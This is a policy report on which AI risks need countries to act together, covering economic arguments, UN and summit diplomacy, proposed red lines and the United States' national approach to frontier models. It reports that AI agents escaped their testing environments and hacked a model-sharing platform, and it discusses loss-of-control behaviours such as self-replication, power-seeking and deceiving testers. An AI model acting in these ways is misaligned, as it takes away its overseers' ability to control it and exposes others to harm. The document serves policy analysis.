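# Which AI risks need countries to act together

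## What makes an AI risk a matter for more than one country

A fraudster can use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate a relative's voice, an employer's software can turn down good applicants because of their sex or race, and a model with enough biological information might help someone make a weapon. Governments deal with most harms from AI at home, through criminal law, consumer law and regulators. Many governments, scientists and AI companies now think domestic law will not be enough for a smaller number of harms, and that states will have to act together on them. They disagree about which harms these are and what states should do.

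The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Few countries build them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People almost everywhere use frontier models, so most governments' exposure to AI risk depends on rules that other governments write.

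A globally significant AI risk here means one so severe and so able to cross borders that no country can protect itself alone. Coordinated international action means anything countries do together about a risk, from shared testing and warnings to binding treaties.

### Why one country's rules may not protect it

In economics, an externality is harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A cross-border externality is harm that falls outside the country whose rules allowed it. Suppose a government lets companies release powerful models with little testing. Its own economy benefits from the faster releases, but if somebody uses one of the models to start an epidemic, most of the victims will live in other countries. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will accept more risk than it would if it counted everyone's.

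Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation of models that can help with chemistry, synthetic biology and hacking may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts it, because people can access AI products from abroad and harm from accidents and misuse crosses borders. States with looser rules may also gain a competitive edge, and Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* of a regulatory race to the bottom, with autonomous weapons as their example.

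A second idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good is often not the sum of the contributions, as is usually assumed. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount everyone enjoys equals the smallest contribution. The standard example is a low-lying island where each household builds its own stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are. Under a best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution. A published technique for making models safer is close to a best-shot good, since one country can develop it and the rest can copy it.

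Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the dyke, though the comparison is inexact. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries each have an independent 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe that would reach all ten. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Now suppose some of them adopt strict safety rules that cut their own chance to 0.1%.

| Countries that adopt strict rules | Yearly chance of a catastrophe for all ten |
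|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 8.7% |
| Nine | 1.9% |
| All ten | 1.0% |

A country that acts alone pays the whole cost of its rules and lowers its own danger by less than one percentage point. When nine countries act, the remaining danger is 1.9%, and more than half of it comes from the tenth. Even if the nine eliminated their own share, they would still face the 1% from the tenth country, and their money would then do more good abroad than at home.

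The same figures also count against a strict weakest-link reading. Nine careful countries remove about four fifths of the danger without the tenth. On the island, by contrast, nine high dykes and one low one protect no better than ten low ones. An agreement that leaves a country out can therefore be well worth having, provided that country isn't the main source of the risk. With frontier models so concentrated in two countries, the missing country could easily be the main source.

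The number of countries whose carelessness could endanger others will probably grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Many countries are also poorly prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group with foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling how AI systems are deployed.

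A country may be willing to act and still be the weak link because it lacks money or skill. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox on their own, so the eradication campaign depended on others to pay. The campaign nearly failed for lack of funding, even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

### Five tests for a globally significant risk

Externalities are everywhere in modern economies, and most of them never lead to a treaty. Five tests help to pick out the AI risks with the best claim to joint action:

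1. The harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
2. It would cross borders.
3. National action alone would fail to prevent it.
4. Rival states share an interest in preventing it.
5. States can put the rule they want into words and check whether others keep it.

Each of the five tests draws on published work, but this report groups them for comparison, and the set is not an established standard.

Severity is a criterion from the study of risk, and on its own it excludes very few AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers repeated rounds of questions. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm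 on an equivalent scale. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths (Hurricane Katrina alone passed it), which may partly explain why so many risks met the definition.

Irreversibility narrows the list of risks further, because countries can't wait to see what happens if the harm can't be undone. For harms that are widespread and hard to undo, the World Internet Conference group recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, goes further and argues that the magnitude of the threat obliges states to take it seriously even where its probability is unclear. But a sufficiently frightening story about almost any technology would meet that standard, so severity has to be considered alongside the other tests.

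The governments at the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, said many AI risks were "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which quotes them, adds that the forces driving AI development make such cooperation extremely hard.

Whether an AI risk is a matter for more than one country depends partly on what crosses the border. A country can regulate how people use imported software, but an infection arrives regardless of what that country permits.

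The test of national failure rests on the economics already described and on work about when regulation should become international. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) names four factors that push states toward international regulation. Two of them, cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage (firms moving to escape strict rules), fit the tests above. The other two, uneven capacity to govern and the need for compatible national standards, can justify cooperation on matters that don't threaten anyone's survival, so the five tests are narrower than the framework they draw on.

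For countries to act together on an AI risk, their shared fear of it has to outweigh their reasons not to cooperate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that countries gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities, but would rather keep their own advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds reasons a rival might avoid even safety work. Cooperation could speed up AI everywhere, help the other side more, expose sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. Scientists, at least, have found a common fear. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports that Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Venice agreed that loss of control (AI systems acting against their operators' intentions, with people unable to stop them reliably) or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, though these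 researchers were not negotiating for their governments.

The last test is verification, the arms control term for how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. According to the Venice statement, trusted verification has let states commit to agreements despite wider tensions. Without it, a state could sign an agreement and carry on in secret through classified programmes or private companies, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

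### A pandemic and a hiring tool

Two cases at opposite ends show how the tests work.

| Test | Engineered pandemic | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, hard to reverse | Could kill millions; nobody can recall a pathogen | Serious for those rejected; employers can withdraw the software and courts can award damages |
| Crosses borders | Infection spreads wherever the release happens | The vendor may be foreign, but the harm falls where the employer uses the product |
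| National action fails | A country can prepare, but cannot police laboratories abroad | A country can ban, fine or audit |
| Rivals share an interest | A pathogen could reach every government's own people | Governments differ on what counts as unfair, and one country's hiring does not endanger another |
| Rule can be stated and checked | Easy to state, hard to check | Anti-discrimination law can state it, and national auditors can check it |

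The case for joint action is much stronger for the pandemic, but the last test, whether states can cooperate, is harder for it to meet. Much biological knowledge and equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so an inspector may find the same machines in a vaccine plant and a weapons programme. Severity, reach and national failure can show that states need to cooperate, but they don't show whether cooperation is feasible.

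The tests also do not measure how serious a harm is. Tallberg and colleagues describe two failures of automated government. In Australia, the government rescinded 400,000 debts wrongly issued under "Robodebt", a scheme for detecting mistaken social security payments. In the Netherlands, the use of an algorithm led to wrongful demands for repayment of child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government resigned. Both failures were grave, and in both cases the remedy came late, through national politics.

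Bias still has an international side. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underpin applications in many sectors and countries, so one fault can spread through all of them. Regulators in fifty countries might then have to find the same flaw separately, and some would lack the staff to do it. This is a good reason to share test results but a weaker reason for a treaty, because each country keeps the power to protect its own applicants.

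### What coordination costs

Acting together has drawbacks even when the risk is real. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main ones are that coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation in regulation, and can require long talks among countries with different priorities and values. It also leaves governments less room to fit rules to their own economies and institutions.

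Nobody yet knows which AI rules work well, and countries that try different ones can learn from each other's mistakes. Under a single global rule, countries lose this chance to compare, a loss that is easy to underrate, and any mistake in the rule affects all of them.

Slow rulemaking is a particular problem with AI because models improve from month to month while major laws take years. For example, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which these rules may not account for. A treaty is harder to update than a national law because amending it means reopening talks with every country that signed it.

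Agreements can also collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that one administration may negotiate safety standards and the next abandon them. How serious these problems are depends on the form cooperation takes. Countries give up little sovereignty by sharing a warning system, but they would give up a great deal to a body with power over national laboratories. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and finds both advantages and disadvantages in centralising.

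### Where governments have taken up the question

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The mandate for the International AI Safety Report came from the Bletchley summit. By the New Delhi summit, the title had changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Impact Summit", and the Indian minister's foreword to the 2026 report ties safety closely to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

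The United Nations built a parallel track open to all its members. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel presented its first report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, where, according to IISD (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. (A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree must never be allowed.)

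The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, discussed AI early but in general terms. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records formal meetings in July 2023, under the British presidency, and in December 2024, on the initiative of the United States. South Korea presided over another debate on 24 September 2025.

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that AI makes dual-use cyber,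 biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. In the General Assembly's General Debate that month, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from 5 four years earlier.

Speakers at the UN Security Council disagreed about joint action. The United States opposed global governance. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). China's ambassador wanted a wider agenda that included access to the technology (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow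 agreements that every country could support (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

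## The view that countries should first agree on a short list of extreme risks

Amodei's proposal to the Security Council reflects a wider view that governments should first agree on a short list of extreme risks every country has reason to fear, and settle most AI questions at home for now. Groups of Chinese and Western scientists have backed versions of this idea since 2024, and a Mumbai think tank and the heads of some AI companies have joined them.

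### The case for starting small

The United States and China compete over chips and computing power, and each would be pleased to see the other fall behind, but neither would gain if a terrorist group used a model to start an epidemic. The two governments could agree on a rule against that danger without trusting each other or sharing values, as long as each thinks it is safer with the rule than without it. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argued in a July speech that seeing the same threat may be enough for strategic rivals to cooperate.

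A narrow rule is also easier for governments to accept. Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so a government that promises not to make them with AI gives up nothing it openly claims to want. It also keeps its own policies on privacy, copyright and jobs, where national values differ most, so it has much less reason to worry about losing sovereignty.

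The Trump administration's conduct is some evidence for this, because it is hostile to global AI governance but has been willing to discuss AI and weapons. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. At the Assembly a year earlier, he had offered to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

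Regulators mostly learn from failure. Air crashes led to safer procedures, and financial crises led to stricter supervision. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the worry that some AI failures could be too large to allow a second attempt. This worry gives supporters another reason to address extreme risks before common ones.

Some history supports this view. The article on GCSP's site cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as fields where states began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. Nuclear arms control fits this pattern well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, to ban nuclear tests everywhere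 except underground, where they could not agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on US and Soviet missiles in 1972.

Aviation is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Paris Convention of 1919, an early treaty on flight, was already fairly broad. It covered sovereignty over airspace, the registration of aircraft, certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences. States also had a commercial reason to agree, since airlines needed aircraft that could cross borders. A ban on AI-made weapons offers no similar commercial incentive. Timing also complicates the nuclear precedent, since the agreements of 1963 came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

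### What each proposal asks for

The most detailed proposal is Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report that the Mumbai think tank launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It covers four categories of extreme risk:

- **Cyber escalation:** AI could automate large attacks, and its use in nuclear early-warning systems could leave leaders less time to decide.
- **Biological and chemical uplift:** Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other means, such as a web search.
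- **Mass manipulation:** Governments or groups could run influence campaigns on a new scale.
- **Loss of control:** The worrying abilities include self-replication, acquiring resources and deceiving the people who test the system.

The think tank proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks rather than a world regulator. Founding Fuel sets out its five parts:

1. An accord would define unacceptable uses, including AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI capable of irreversible loss of human control.
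2. A protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks.
3. An exchange would collect reports of incidents, near misses and newly found weaknesses.
4. An insurance facility would cover high-risk systems, on the theory that insurers would demand strict safety standards first.
5. A "two-key" system would require both the developer and an independent overseer to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

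Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, added at the launch that countries could agree on a computing threshold for high-risk models, on testing before deployment and on a register of dangerous incidents.

Descriptions of the compact differ on how many risks it covers. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a note from one of the launch's co-hosts, describes safeguards against two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In the article on GCSP's site, Waslekar aims to address all four risks. The difference matters for the negotiations because rules on manipulation would probably be much harder to agree on than rules on weapons.

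Greminger called the compact "a rather light form of regulation". That description seems fair for the standards and the incident exchange but not for the two-key system, which would amount to licensing for the models it covered. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and offers developers a voluntary framework, with up to 30 days of government access before release. The United States would have to reverse that policy, which is only months old, to accept the whole compact.

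The most original idea in Strategic Foresight Group's compact is that countries that build no frontier models can set safety conditions for any AI system sold in their markets, through certification, insurance and government purchasing. A large group of importing countries could then pressure a developer whose own government had refused to sign. The approach is weak against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Customs rules and purchasing contracts can do little to stop people from downloading a free file.

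The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 is much shorter but in one respect more demanding. Its signatories, who included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines already operational and "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place. They left governments to draw the lines, but said the lines should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and should hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The Future Society (2026) reports that the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI governance, later held closed-door sessions on how diplomacy could produce measurable, enforceable red lines.

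The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series of meetings that produced the Venice statement, had been more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system, they wrote, should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
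- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Several of these red lines limit what a system can do, which is stricter than limiting how people use it. A ban on use punishes people who misuse a capable model but leaves the model on the market. If the capability itself is banned, the model may not be built or released at all, and regulators would need an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) good enough to detect the capability in advance. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to implementation and asked for emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurances from developers and independent research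 on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they repeated the call for red lines that states could verify.

Speaking to the Security Council, Amodei named two risks of global scope, misuse and loss of control. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three of his suggestions. The Council could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI. It could also help build evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, and establish common global standards for testing models for these two risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also lists stronger verification and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

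Amodei wants considerably more from governments at home than from rival countries. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, in a June 2026 essay, he proposed that outside assessors test powerful models and that the state be able to block or reverse their deployment if they pose an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. This difference fits the logic of a short list, which is to ask rivals only for what they might all accept. Also in June 2026, three heads of AI companies jointly called for laws against a single danger, biological weapons made with AI.

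### Where the lists match and where they part

Two more documents, both published in July 2025, help show how far the agreement extends. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, produced the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.

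| List | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Mass manipulation | Loss of control | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Foresight Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Yes, as engineered pandemics | Not by name | Yes | Yes | Disinformation, mass unemployment, human rights violations |
| International Dialogues, Beijing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as self-replication, power seeking and deception | |
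| Amodei at the Security Council | Yes | Not as a separate risk | No | Yes | |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Biological weapons are on every list and were the only subject of the company heads' call in June. The danger means much the same thing everywhere: a model helps someone make a weapon they could not have made otherwise. How much current models help is a separate question.

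Loss of control is also on all six lists, but they agree less about what it covers. The Beijing scientists broke it into particular behaviours, while the think tank describes an outcome, irreversible loss of human control. A government could accept a ban on self-replicating AI and still disagree with other governments about whether an agent escaping a test environment counts as loss of control. The article on GCSP's site lists loss of control among "the four risks nobody disputes" but also calls it the most debated and hardest to define.

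The lists differ on manipulation and, to a lesser degree, on cyberattacks. One likely reason is that governments do both themselves. A rule against AI-driven hacking or propaganda would restrain the signatories' own intelligence services, whereas a rule against helping terrorists make pathogens mainly restrains other people. States therefore have less shared interest in limiting these two risks than in limiting weapons, however much damage the two might cause.

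The centralisation of power is missing from all six lists, although experts rank it highly. The 272 experts in the Delphi study also chose their top three concerns from its 24 risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% picked the centralisation of power. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks therefore stood out, but nearly three quarters of the panel left them out of their top three. The experts were choosing what worried them most rather than what states should negotiate first, but their answers suggest less agreement than the short lists do.

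### Whether similar lists amount to agreement

Countries can name a danger without committing to act on it. The article on GCSP's site cites several documents as evidence that the major powers are beginning to agree, but only some of them are legally binding. South Korea's AI Framework Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws, while the American executive order sets up a voluntary scheme. The framework cited for the United Arab Emirates comes from a company, G42. The Shanghai framework comes from a laboratory and a safety organisation, so it is useful evidence of how a Chinese laboratory views loss of control, but it doesn't bind the Chinese government.

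Governments can also agree about a danger but disagree about what to do. At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international bodies should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A state can hold that position and still fear every risk on the short list. Not everyone who followed the diplomacy of mid-2026 saw countries converging, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) shows.

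The six lists are also less independent than they appear, because some of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio signed both the Red Lines call and the Beijing statement, and he chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework and, according to ICT4Peace, sent its head of international governance to speak at the launch of the compact. GCSP co-hosted that launch. Three days earlier, its website had carried the article on convergence, which cites the think tank's report to support its argument. If a small community of specialists wrote most of the lists, their similarity mainly shows that those specialists agree with each other.

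Talks on autonomous weapons are a harder test because states had to negotiate a rule, and a narrow subject was evidently not enough to get them to agree on one. Most countries wanted a treaty. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but they failed. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

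Supporters of a short list have a good answer to this last case. Armies want autonomous weapons, and the leading developers expect to gain from them. No government stands to gain from a terrorist's pathogen or from an AI system that nobody can control. The Geneva talks therefore show that narrowness fails without a shared interest, which is the supporters' own reason for choosing weapons and loss of control over other subjects. (The answer is less convincing for a state that runs a secret weapons programme, or one that thinks it can control a system its rivals can't.)

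Supporters can reply that the overlapping authors come from both sides of the Pacific. Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. When specialists on both sides define a danger in the same words, they have done part of the negotiators' work. Greminger similarly argues that converging views of a threat can lead to converging responses. As a recent example, supporters can cite the Center on International Cooperation, which counts a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the results of September 2026.

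A further reply is that a list has value even if nobody acts on it yet. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis, and recommends having a text ready for that moment. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases. A full draft had existed for years before agreement was politically possible, so governments could move quickly once it was. Chatham House says states must settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance in advance. Most of the short lists only name the dangers, so they are still far from ready by that standard. The Strategic Foresight Group's compact goes furthest, but states have not negotiated its text.

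The similar lists are therefore decent evidence about where talks should start, but weak evidence that the talks would succeed. It would be much stronger evidence if two rival governments accepted the same written obligation, even a small one.

### What became of the end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline set in the Red Lines call. It is less than four weeks away, and they have no international agreement on red lines, let alone one with working enforcement.

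The closest thing to a response is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents, and talks on a UN institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding and does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments would step in. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

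Guterres has since asked for a later date. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his appeal on 24 November, so the new target is late 2027. He leaves office at the end of December, so it will be up to his successor to press governments to meet the target.

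## The view that each country should handle these risks itself

Guterres's new target depends heavily on the United States, which builds most of the leading models and whose government rejects global rules for them. American officials want each country to manage AI through its own laws and institutions and share methods voluntarily. Russia took a similar position on controls at the Security Council.

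### What the American government has said

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised to watch the technology through the Justice Department. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he acknowledged that every major technology brings challenges, but compared people who fear AI to those who predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. He also said that AI was a race with China and that the United States was winning it "by a lot".

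Michael Kratsios gave the Security Council a more careful version the next day. He supported international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance", and he saw no reason to pause development, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). The American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, he said, and other governments should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* records the domestic measures he offered as proof of responsibility: testing new models with the companies, coordinating repairs to software flaws, and clarifying which existing laws the police can use. (Both men said "superintelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general. Researchers normally keep the word for systems far beyond human ability.)

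The US position has barely changed all year. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the months that followed. In November, at talks with President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

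The administration opposes a global regulator but has been willing to consider narrower joint measures. These include a limited deal with Beijing on AI incidents and Trump's 2025 offer on biological weapons, though The Washington Times (2025) noted that he gave few details of the offer.

### Why a government might prefer to act alone

A treaty has to define what it regulates, and the trouble with computing thresholds suggests that such definitions can quickly become outdated. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that "the model" is the right thing to regulate, since companies adjust their models almost weekly and may soon build ones that never stop learning. He would regulate the company instead. While specialists still disagree about this, it is unwise to write a guess into a treaty that needs the consent of more than a hundred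 governments.

National governments can also change course quickly. The White House called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 and signed a revised one on 2 June. The revision cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. The UN moves far more slowly, as it has in the talks on autonomous weapons. The Stimson Center observes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams.

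The same episode weakens another common argument for national control, that interest groups can capture global bodies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the May ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run AI companies, had helped delay a rule about AI companies. Supporters of national control can answer that American voters are able to remove a government that gives in to lobbying, which they cannot do with an international secretariat, and that the government's mistake binds no other country. That seems right, but it only shows that capture is easier to correct at home and gives no reason to think it happens less often there.

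The argument that some countries would cheat is stronger. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. An American company that broke an AI treaty would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own staff, while a state laboratory in a closed country would have much less to fear. So the treaty could restrain the country that obeyed it but not its rival.

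How much the fear of cheating matters depends on what a country gives up by following the rule. The fear is a good reason to refuse a limit on how capable models may become, because the leader would lose its lead if the other side cheated. But the narrowest items on the short list, such as a duty to stop models from helping terrorists make pathogens, demand very little. Fear of cheating is a rather poor reason to refuse them, since the United States would want to keep that safeguard even if China dropped it.

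Ball proposes acting at home first, with the government authorising private bodies to run voluntary certification for AI developers. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards to stop them competing by being lax. Ball thinks international governance has shortcomings as a framework for the transition to advanced AI, which he distinguishes from whatever follows it, but he does not dismiss international governance altogether.

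Other countries could later import a scheme that had worked. In shipping, private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register already inspect vessels on behalf of many governments. But protection from American lawsuits means little to a developer that American courts can't reach. Ball also expects any capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If so, developers outside the scheme could have today's dangerous abilities before the private bodies had finished comparing methods.

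### How the June 2026 order works

Executive Order 14409 shows what national action looks like in practice. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides this with a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
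3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order also creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws and prioritises prosecuting hackers who use AI. Section 3(c) states that the procedure does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

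The review covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money.

In practice the government has been much tougher than the order's text suggests. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration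 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), both describe the result as licensing in all but name, though they usually disagree about regulation. Just Security notes that a formal permit system would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim.

These interventions are decent evidence for the national view. A government that feared a model limited its release within weeks, and it is hard to imagine a treaty body doing that. The interventions also show how much depends on officials' discretion. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

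That secrecy conflicts with the promise to share best practices, because other countries can't copy methods they haven't seen. The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, until American officials have tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. That is reasonable for any one government, but if every government did the same, each would test alone and voluntary sharing would come last.

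American testing is also poorly funded. The Commerce Department's centre for AI testing receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

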